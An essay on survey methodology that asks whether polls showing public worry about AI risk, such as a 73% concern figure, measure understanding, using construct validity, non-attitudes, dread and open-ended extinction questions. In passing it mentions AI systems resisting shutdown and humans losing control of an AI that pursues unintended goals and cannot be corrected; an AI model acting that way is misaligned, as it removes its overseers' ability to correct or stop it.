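# Measuring Whether the Public Understands AI Risk or Only Fears It

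## What it would mean to understand AI risk, and why worry does not show it

Survey researchers have been asking the public about artificial intelligence for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The questions cover how people use AI, what they hope and fear it will do, and how they want governments to regulate it. Campaigners, legislators and journalists quote the answers, and when a large majority is worried, they often take this as a sign that the public understands the danger.

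*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 30, 2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very, 35% somewhat). Because the question measures only concern, it doesn't distinguish a concerned person who has followed the research on AI systems that resist shutdown from one who once saw a film about robots. The quarter who were not concerned are probably just as mixed. Some may have weighed the arguments and rejected them, while others may never have heard them.

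### What there is to understand

Psychologists have already defined what it means to understand other hazards. Neil Weinstein, a psychologist at Rutgers University, testified for the US government in its lawsuit against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies about how well people understood the risks of smoking. *Written Direct Examination of Neil Weinstein, Ph.D* lists four things a person has to grasp about any hazard: what the ill effects are, how likely they are, how vulnerable that person is, and how easy or hard it would be to avoid the harm. By that standard, Weinstein concluded, people had a "limited and superficial understanding" of the risks of smoking. Most Americans know that smoking causes serious disease, but they can know that without knowing most of what is on Weinstein's list.

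The list for AI should be slightly different. Personal vulnerability matters less, because many of the feared harms would fall on everybody at once, and the list should also include knowing that experts disagree about much of AI risk. The sample questions below are invented.

| Part of understanding | A question that would test it | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems do | Does a chatbot look up every fact before stating it? | Yes |
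| How harm could arise | Which of these stories describes misuse, and which an accident? | Yes |
| How likely and how severe each harm is | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction this century? | Not for harms without precedent |
| What experts dispute | Do AI researchers broadly agree on that chance? | Yes |
| What would reduce the risk | Would a block on weapon-making instructions protect anyone's job? | Often |

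"How harm could arise" covers at least four things. An AI system can cause an accident, as when a diagnostic tool misreads a scan. People can misuse it to commit fraud or break into a computer network. Humans could lose control of it if it pursued something its operators never intended and they could not correct or stop it. And it can disrupt a society while working as designed, by putting people out of work or concentrating power in a few companies. A person can be expert in one of these and know little about the others. A fraud investigator and a machine-learning researcher might both answer "very concerned" while understanding different risks.

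Likelihood and severity also need separate questions. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) adapts the definition of risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. A worry score doesn't show how a person combined the two. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and finds that intolerable may tick the same box as someone who thinks extinction is close to certain. People also confuse a hazard, which is anything that could do harm, with a risk, which also depends on exposure to the hazard. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a document about food safety, notes that even professional risk communicators mix them up. A model that can write malicious code is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on who can use it and how good the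 defences are.

### Where there is no answer key

It is hard to test whether people understand how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Researchers who know the technology well give estimates ranging from practically zero to more likely than not, and there are no past cases to settle the question. A survey can collect the public's estimates, but nobody can score them for accuracy.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a small study from Harvard, reports on the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if development went on unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who had been less familiar with the subject tended to change their estimates more.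 The paper interprets the shift as genuine belief updating, partly because people whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence. That may be right, but an audience whose median fell to 30% would also have updated, and there is no true value to compare either number with. People may have learned a great deal at the event, but the rise in their estimates cannot establish that they did.

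Questions about mechanisms are easier to mark. *The Inconvenient Public*, a paper on how people understand the products they use, distinguishes knowing how large the risks and benefits are (quantitative understanding) from knowing how risks come about and how people can control them (qualitative understanding). Users need the qualitative kind to notice that something is going wrong. For AI, a test could check whether people know that developers train a language model on text instead of writing its answers by hand, or that training can reward behaviour the developers did not want. An optimist and a pessimist who both know the field should get the same marks.

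Respondents can also be right or wrong about how much scientists disagree over AI risk. It is wrong to believe that scientists agree AI will wipe out humanity, or that no serious scientist worries about it.

Such an answer key has to be kept up to date. Dreksler and colleagues warn that findings about AI opinion can date quickly as the technology and public awareness change. Test questions date in the same way, so an item about what AI cannot do may penalise the best-informed people a year or two later. Whoever chooses the items also has some power over who passes.

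### What a question measures

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and their terms apply here. Construct validity is the degree to which a question or test measures what its users say it measures. The "construct" is an attribute nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or understanding.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained the idea with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would also sweat at a fail. Other correlations support the anxiety interpretation.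 Scores on X also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

The 73% figure is a valid count of people who say they are concerned. Using it as a measure of understanding requires further evidence, and some of the existing evidence counts against it. Cronbach and Meehl recommend comparing groups that ought to differ. If concern measured understanding, people who work on AI ought to be more concerned than everyone else. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios from a list of 71, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw lower risks than the public did. They may be wrong or biased toward their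 own field, so this does not make low worry the informed answer, but it does make worry hard to use as a stand-in for knowledge.

Researchers sometimes measure worry in place of understanding. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) has a scale for "explicit AI risk awareness" on which participants rate their concern about twelve dangers from 1 (not concerned at all) to 5 (very concerned). Someone who knew all about the twelve and judged them small would score at the bottom, far below a very worried person who had never heard of half of them.

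Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure of one thing, such as understanding, is not just a measure of another, such as general worry. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Their classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was no sign of a separate social intelligence. A scale of "AI risk understanding" would have the same defect if its scores rose and fell with people's worry about crime and the economy.

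Answers to two questions can also correlate just because the questions share a format. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske revisited, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Presumably the raters were mostly recording whether they liked the child. The same problem can arise in an AI survey that puts concern and self-assessed knowledge on the same five-point scale. It is safer to measure each in two ways, such as testing understanding with both multiple-choice questions and an explanation in the respondent's own words.

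Reliability is a lower standard, requiring only that a measure give consistent results when researchers repeat it or ask in nearly the same way. A worry question can be highly reliable without measuring understanding. AI literacy scales do not always meet even this standard. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues tested the most cited validated scale on 122 Americans. They found low correlations for 47 of the 66 pairs of items, could not reproduce the scale's original structure, and discarded the scale.

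### Answers with no opinion behind them

Some of the 73% may have had no view until the interviewer called. A non-attitude is an answer that a person with no previous view makes up on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse got the idea from repeated interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable. Answers to the least stable question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, almost perfectly fitted a model in which a minority held fixed views and everyone else answered as if at random. The biographical article *Philip Converse* dates the term "non-attitudes" to a 1970 essay.

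Converse checked whether badly written questions were to blame for this instability. He picked out people who had shown an interest in a subject without being asked about it, elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much more stable, which suggests the questions worked for people who already cared about it.

A steady national figure in AI polls does not rule out non-attitudes, or answers given without a real opinion behind them, because random changes of mind in both directions cancel out. The total could stay at 73% from one poll to the next while a large share of people switched sides. Finding out would take repeated interviews with the same people. Weinstein (2003), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Risk Perceptions*, raised a related doubt about health surveys, where respondents rate dangers they had never considered until a researcher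 brought them up. Weinstein imagined adolescents answering "yeah, that might happen" without the risk seeming real to them.

### Dread

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad a danger is, together with the feeling it arouses. The psychologist Paul Slovic did most to show how much the feeling matters. Slovic and colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards on many qualities, and in a 1987 article in *Science* Slovic reported that these qualities could largely be reduced to two. One was dread, which people felt towards hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The other was unfamiliarity, which described hazards that were new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more regulation they wanted.

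The wording of a question about AI and human survival is enough to bring catastrophe and loss of control to mind. A public that knew nothing about AI would therefore probably express plenty of concern, and one that knew a lot might too. Dread is not a sign of ignorance either. Slovic argued that laypeople consider factors that a count of expected deaths omits, such as whether the people exposed had any choice.

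Feeling can also carry over from one judgement to another. Brauner and colleagues note from earlier research that people tend to see technologies they find useful as safe, and technologies they find risky as less useful. A single overall like or dislike of a technology could produce both its risk rating and its usefulness rating.

Worry is still worth measuring. Weinstein interviewed people about Lyme disease and followed up with 745 of them more than a year later to see who had got the new vaccine. Worry predicted vaccination somewhat better than percentage estimates of the chance of infection, but a choice between "likely" and "unlikely" predicted it better than either. After serious tornadoes hit three communities, residents who felt very anxious about tornadoes took fewer precautions at first. Those who kept thinking about tornadoes took more, and estimates of likelihood predicted neither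 the early precautions nor the later ones. Anxiety and preoccupation are both part of the emotional side of risk, but they can predict opposite behavior, and a single "how concerned are you" question could be measuring either.

### The deficit model and its critics

Testing the public's knowledge of AI raises an old argument about the deficit model, the view that people distrust or fear a technology because they know too little about it, and that more information would make them accept it. This view still appears in writing about AI. Brauner and colleagues describe a gap in public understanding that often leads to "irrational fears", and call for more AI literacy, although they also cite a study in which better-informed people saw more risk. Campaigners reverse the deficit model when they assume that anyone calm about AI has not yet heard the arguments for worrying.

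Opponents of the deficit idea may have given it its name. Nerlich (2017) found no denigration of the public in the 1985 British report on public understanding of science. A 1988 article by Robin Millar and Brian Wynne was among the earliest discussions of a deficit that Nerlich found.

The critics' best-known case came later, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992). Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain had brought down radioactive caesium from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Scientists first said there would be no effects. Six weeks later the government announced a three-week ban on sheep sales in the area, then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which lock caesium away, but the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, from which the grass kept taking up caesium and passing it to the lambs. When scientists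 fenced sheep into plots to test a remedy, the farmers warned that animals used to open fells would lose condition and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

Answer keys can be wrong. A quiz based on the official advice of June 1986 would have marked farmers wrong for doubting the three-week estimate. Wynne argues more broadly that people judge scientific advice by their relationship with the institutions giving it, and the farmers had lived for decades beside the Sellafield nuclear complex, which had a record of secrecy. Somebody who fears AI because they distrust the companies building it is making a similar judgement, and a test on neural networks would not measure that. Ordinary users may have local knowledge too. Participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* raised a wide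 range of risks from different settings, although earlier work had suggested that many people knew of only a few.

Other researchers thought the critics had gone too far. In *Science in society*, Sturgis and Allum (2004) used quantitative methods to test hypotheses from both camps together. They found that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes towards science, though the relationship is less simple than in the deficit model. In *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) judged that the critics' polemic was a valid critique of a common-sense notion among experts but had also confused the issue.

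Researchers can measure knowledge without accepting the deficit model. The model is a claim about what ignorance causes, and testing it requires separate measures of knowledge and worry.

### How many of the worried could be informed

Suppose one survey finds that 73% of a population is worried about AI, and in another survey 30% (an invented figure) pass a knowledge test. How many people are both worried and informed?

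If 73% of the population is worried and 30% passed the test of understanding, the share who are worried and also passed can be anywhere from 3% to 30%. It is at most 30% because only 30% passed, and at least 3% because the two groups add up to 103% of the population. Dividing by 73% gives the share of worried people who understand, which is between 4% and 41%. In general, if a share W is worried and a share K passes, the overlap is at most the smaller of W and K, and at least W + K − 100%, or zero if that is negative.

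| | Smallest overlap | Worry and knowledge unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, pass | 3% | 22% | 30% |
| Worried, fail | 70% | 51% | 43% |
| Not worried, pass | 27% | 8% | 0% |
| Not worried, fail | 0% | 19% | 27% |
| Share of the worried who pass | 4% | 30% | 41% |
| Share of the unworried who pass | 100% | 30% | 0% |

If the overlap between people who worry and people who pass the test is as small as possible, every calm person passes and worry is close to a sign of ignorance. If the overlap is as large as possible, everyone who passes is worried, but more than half of the worried still fail. The two surveys' headline figures would be the same in both cases.

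Counting only strong worry makes the range of possible answers even wider. If 38% are very concerned and 30% pass, the share of the very concerned who understand could be anything from none to 79%. Larger samples would not help, because they would still not show which people gave which answers. Finding that out requires asking the same respondents both sets of questions.

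## Polls that ask how worried people are

Most of the well-known poll results on worry about AI come from closed questions, which offer a fixed list of answers. An interviewer names a danger, asks how concerned the person is, and reads out a few levels of concern to choose from. The question takes seconds to ask, and pollsters can reuse the wording for years. The respondent never has to come up with the danger, explain how it would happen, or compare it with any other.

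### The question behind the 73%

The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll is the 38% who were very concerned plus the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, 11% were not concerned at all, and about 2% gave no answer.

This wording makes concern easy to express. "How concerned are you" presents concern as a matter of degree, so an unconcerned person has to reject what the interviewer has suggested. "Future" sets no date, "could potentially" hedges twice, and threatening human survival is less than ending it, so a person can accept the whole statement and still think the danger is remote. The 73% also depends on counting the "somewhat concerned", who probably include both people with a considered but moderate view and people with no view who want to be agreeable.

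The same poll asked which was more concerning, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% of respondents, and AI agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion, compared with about 2% on the question about human survival. Some concerned people may not have thought about where the harm would come from, while others may have found the two equally bad and had no way to say so.

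Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. But the answers only show how many people put each danger first. Someone who dreads both and leans slightly one way counts the same as someone who dreads only one. People can also pick the more worrying danger without worrying much about either. Although 85% picked humans or agents, 25% were unconcerned about human survival, so at least 10% of adults must have picked one of the two dangers while being unconcerned about survival. Those answers don't necessarily conflict, since harm to humanity can fall well short of extinction.

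A concern question also lets people say they are very concerned about any number of dangers. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% picked robots or AI, against 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. AI finished one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. Opinion may have shifted in the year between the two polls, and they recruited people differently, so the gap between 16% and 73% doesn't measure anything. Still, both figures could be true of the same public, because people can be concerned about AI and think three other things are more likely to kill everyone.

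### From concern to belief

In November 2026 the economist Max Roser, founder of the data website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys about AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026). He quotes the Quinnipiac result, then says that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten the survival of humanity. Roser is careful about survey wording, but here he describes a feeling as a belief.

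Whether 73% is a fair estimate of the share who believe there is a risk depends on what "a risk" means. Anyone concerned that something could happen presumably thinks it possible, as do many of the 14% who are "not so concerned" but find it unlikely. If any chance above zero counts as a risk, the share who believe in one is probably higher than 73%, but that is a very weak belief that plenty of optimists about AI would share. If "a risk" means a serious one, 73% may be too high, because nobody asked the "somewhat concerned" how likely they thought it was.

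Another poll, which the research firm Public First ran for the news site Politico in mid-September 2026, did ask about the size of the risk. It surveyed 2,064 American adults online. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, ten points fewer than the share who were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll released two weeks later. Differences in sampling and wording could easily explain that gap, so Roser's restatement is roughly right even on the stronger meaning.

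The top two answers in the Politico poll add up to 37%, almost the same as the 38% who were "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's. But these may not be the same people, because concern also depends on how bad the harm would be.

The headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) makes the opposite conversion, reporting an estimate of risk as terror. The article covers the same Politico poll and adds that 22% of respondents saw a very small risk or none. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports a poll, and begins by stating that "Americans understand that AI could be used for good or bad". That may well be true, but the evidence that follows is about their optimism, pessimism and worry.

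### Middle answers

Roser compared five surveys mainly to see whether the overall picture stayed the same when the wording changed. The surveys came from Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac (its March 2026 poll), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

The lead of worried answers over hopeful ones varies widely between polls. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2026, 37% said equally both, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, so concern led excitement by nearly six to one. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer. Some 55% said more harm and 34% said more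 good, a ratio of 1.6 to one.

Pew's middle answer may explain part of the difference, by attracting people who lean positive. For Pew to match Quinnipiac's result without it, about 3 points of that 37% would have to go to the negative side and 25 to the positive. But YouGov's 2025 survey also had a middle answer, "neither positive nor negative", which 33% chose, and it found 38% negative and 24% positive, again a ratio of 1.6 to one. So the choice of feelings probably matters too. "Excited" is a strong word, and a person who finds AI useful at work may not feel excited about it. Comparisons between polls can't separate these effects, but experiments that assign different wordings at random could.

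People can also choose a middle answer for different reasons. "Equally concerned and excited" could describe someone who feels both strongly or someone who feels almost nothing. In its March poll, Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both. They could have chosen any of the three answers to Pew's question.

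Roser's title is too broad, because some questions get more positive than negative answers. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about the use of AI in science and technology. More people agreed that it would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%), although 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% valuable ones. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters, in which 56% viewed AI favourably and 36% unfavourably. The five surveys agree only on which side is larger, and the same side is not larger for every question about AI.

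### The trend since 2021

Pew has asked its question for long enough to show a trend. These are the figures in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026):

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
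| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the change happened between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. Since then the figures have barely moved.

Roser notes that the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, but some of the difference could come from a change in Pew's wording. As Roser explains in a note, the 2021 question asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Pew now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The answer options stayed the same, and Pew treats the results as one series. Still, the 2021 definition may have made people think of a fairly harmless product.

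The flat stretch after 2023 doesn't have that problem and is perhaps more interesting. AI systems became far more capable in those three years, and many more people used them. Either what people learned didn't change the balance of their feelings, or they had made up their minds early and didn't need to know much about what AI could do. The question also doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so a person who was a little more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened now would give the same answer both times.

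AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of AI development instead. It interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

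"Too fast" could mean too fast for workers to find new jobs, for the electricity grid, or for anyone to keep control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing work. He could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the I-35 highway, and also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". Both worries would lead to the same answer on the AP-NORC question.

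### Whether people tell the dangers apart

In March 2026, 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI, and 42% said they were somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September, the figures were 38% and 35%. The answers may be similar because many respondents hear "AI" and "concerned" and pay little attention to the rest of the question.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a more direct test by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning. In October 2025 it asked 403 people in the US to rate 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). The concerns included low-quality AI content, job losses, weaponised drones, superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at everything) and the suffering of AI systems. Every pair of concerns correlated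 positively, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried a lot about fake videos, for example, tended to worry a lot about drones too.

The study then used factor analysis, which estimates how many separate things a set of questions measures. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between people's answers. Suppose people who worried about job losses also tended to worry about inequality, and people who worried about drones also tended to worry about superintelligence, but the two pairs of worries were unrelated. Factor analysis would then find two factors. The study instead found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half of the variation in answers across all 16 questions.

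The factor and the correlations are nearly the same piece of evidence for an overall level of concern, though Travis M. presents them as two. Each question correlates perfectly with itself and at about 0.48 with the other 15, so a common factor should account for roughly (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%, of the variance.

The factor could be a general mood about AI. People who dislike the technology may rate everything bad about it as worrying, like the schoolchildren rating their classmates in the 1934 study. It could even be a habit of choosing high numbers, since all 16 questions offered the same five answers. Pollsters try to remove the worst cases. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes dropping 83 interviews because people skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the median time, or gave the same answer to every item in the survey's grids. Somebody who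 merely leans towards "very concerned" would still be counted.

But the same factor could come from a reasonable belief that the dangers are linked. A more capable AI would be better at writing scams, replacing office staff and steering drones. Anyone who expects rapid progress, or doubts that governments will regulate it, has reason to worry about all three.

Asking people about worries unrelated to AI (a test of discriminant validity) would help to separate the two explanations. So would checking which AI concerns correlate most strongly. If people reason about causes, their concern about job losses should correlate more strongly with concern about inequality than with concern about AI suffering, whereas general anxiety would raise all three together. The ratings in the Clearer Thinking study covered only AI, so a broader tendency to worry remains a possible explanation.

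The other half of the variance is partly random noise, but it also suggests that people distinguish between dangers. Participants worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, just above low-quality content, though many of the middle ranks were too close to separate. AI suffering ranked last by a clear margin. More conservative participants were slightly less concerned about inequality and bias, but not about the other 14 dangers, which is hard to explain if everyone was only reporting a mood.

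Americans also drew distinctions in Quinnipiac's March poll. They expected AI to do more harm than good in education by 64% to 27%, but were almost evenly split on health care (45% to 43%). Seventy percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of people with a job were concerned that it would make their own obsolete. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) missed this difference when it reported that growing majorities feared AI would "take away their jobs", although 69% of workers were not worried about theirs.

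### Who answers

All five of Roser's surveys use probability samples, chosen at random so that each person in the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers. The other four use online panels that recruit members at random, mostly by post. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up to answer surveys, usually for payment.

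Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In one that Roser cites, a fifth of young American adults (those under 30) agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same statement to its own randomly recruited panel, and only 3% of that age group agreed.

Careless answers could produce an error like that, and they distort rare opinions much more than common ones. Suppose that 18% of a panel (an invented figure) agree with whatever the screen shows, and the rest answer honestly. An opinion that 3% of people really hold would then appear at about 20%, while one that 73% hold would appear at 78%. An opt-in poll can therefore be roughly right that most people are worried about AI but far off on how many hold an extreme view. In YouGov's opt-in survey, for example, 3% of respondents put a zombie apocalypse among the likeliest causes of human extinction, and some of them were presumably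 joking or not reading.

A randomly recruited sample can still be unrepresentative, because many of the people invited never take part. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. AP-NORC weighted its July survey by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. If people who find AI interesting are more willing to answer questions about it, those weights may not remove the bias. The published margin of error doesn't include that bias either, since it covers only chance differences between samples.

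### Measuring direction and change

Closed questions about worry work well for showing which way opinion leans and whether it is changing. Many of a question's faults matter less when a pollster repeats the same wording with a sample drawn in the same way, because the faults are roughly the same each time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its core AI questions in this way, interviewing 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026).

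Quinnipiac has also repeated its question about harm and good in daily life. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm rose 11 points, from 44% to 55%. The share without an opinion fell 7 points, from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell 4 points, from 38% to 34%. The polls can't show how individuals' answers changed, but more of the rise seems to have come from people forming an opinion than from people changing one.

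By September the figures were 53% and 34%, almost the same as in March. That month the head of Anthropic had called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and the head of its rival OpenAI had endorsed the idea. If the 73% was a reaction to that month's news, it is unclear why answers to this more general question barely changed.

Repeated polls can also show whose level of worry is changing. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Liberals may have learned more about AI in those three years, or they may have followed their political allies.

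## Open-ended questions and what people say in their own words

An unprompted question is an open question that doesn't name AI or a particular danger, so respondents must raise the subject themselves. Someone who has never connected AI with extinction can't agree with the idea just to be polite, because nobody has suggested it.

When a question doesn't mention AI, people answer with whatever comes to mind in a few seconds, which depends on their memory and on recent news. Researchers then have to sort the answers into categories, a step called coding, and their rules can change the result. In 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open conversations about AI with people in Britain. More people brought up misuse and online harms (32%) than ethics, fairness and social impact (26%), but misuse had fewer mentions in total, so which concern ranks higher depends on whether researchers count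 people or mentions.

### Naming three causes of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of existential risk from AI, has asked Americans an unprompted question since December 2022. Respondents list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. Anyone who includes AI counts as "aware". "Robots" and "computers" also qualify, but "technology" does not. Each wave has about 300 participants from Prolific, an online opt-in panel.

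| Wave | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

With samples this small, the step from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The last two rises are too big for that.

The Existential Risk Observatory wrote that its own 24% figure was not, by itself, "a very meaningful number", because some participants did not take the questions seriously and some contradicted themselves. It repeated the warning about the 34%. It is more confident that the percentage is rising, and suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of publicity about "rogue AI" caused the latest jump.

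News coverage can change these answers. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory asked 350 Americans the question, showed each of them one article or video about the danger, and asked again. Depending on the item, between about 30% and 52% now named AI for the first time or ranked it higher. They may have learned something, but repeating the subject of an article you have just read takes very little understanding. News can also change answers to closed questions. YouGov found that the share of Britons who picked nuclear war from a list of likely causes of extinction rose from 43% to 61% after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the shares for the other causes hardly changed. The rise may have been a sensible response to events.

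The series' label "aware" is misleading. It includes a person who writes "robots" because of a film, but excludes one who has read the research and thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are all more likely. When a reader raised this objection, the group accepted it but doubted that it mattered much, since few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But people may not need serious worries to fill three blanks, since they will usually find something to write.

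Experts might score poorly on this kind of measure. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3% named existential risk, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation. The article's title is wrong, because a researcher whose second-biggest worry was extinction would not be in the 3%. But if people who work on AI rarely name extinction first, mentioning it is a poor test of knowledge.

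### A British survey with different rules

Rethink Priorities (2024), a think tank, put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in summer 2024. It also used Prolific, but weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as natural disasters (10%). Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%).

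A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Climate change ranks first only if nuclear weapons and other kinds of war are counted as separate categories, because some form of war or weapon appeared on 75% of lists. The rule for AI was a little stricter than the American one, since it covered robots and artificial intelligence but didn't mention computers.

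Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often, although the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. Rethink Priorities had no firm explanation, but suggested that more of these voters had space left on their lists because fewer of them named climate change. American figures are consistent with this. When YouGov asked Americans to choose from a list in August 2025, 56% of Democrats picked climate change and 12% picked AI, compared with 12% and 18% of Republicans. In general, though, Democrats are not less worried about AI than Republicans.

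This makes it hard to tell which way the American series is biased. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives, so such a sample could exaggerate the national rise. But liberals are also more likely to use one of their limited answers on climate change, which would lower the figure for AI.

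### Why worry figures are so much higher

In spring 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That April, only 12% of the Prolific participants put AI on their lists. In 2026, 34% listed AI, while 73% were concerned about it in the Quinnipiac University Poll. Surveys that let people pick up to three causes from a list help explain the gap, because they name AI but still limit how many causes people can choose.

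| Place and time | Concerned about AI and human survival | Picked AI from a list of causes | Named AI unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, spring 2023 | 46% | | 12% |
| Britain, 2023 (list) and 2024 (unprompted) | | 17% | 9% |
| US, August 2025 (list) and December 2025 (unprompted) | | 16% | 24% |
| US, 2026 | 73% | | 34% |

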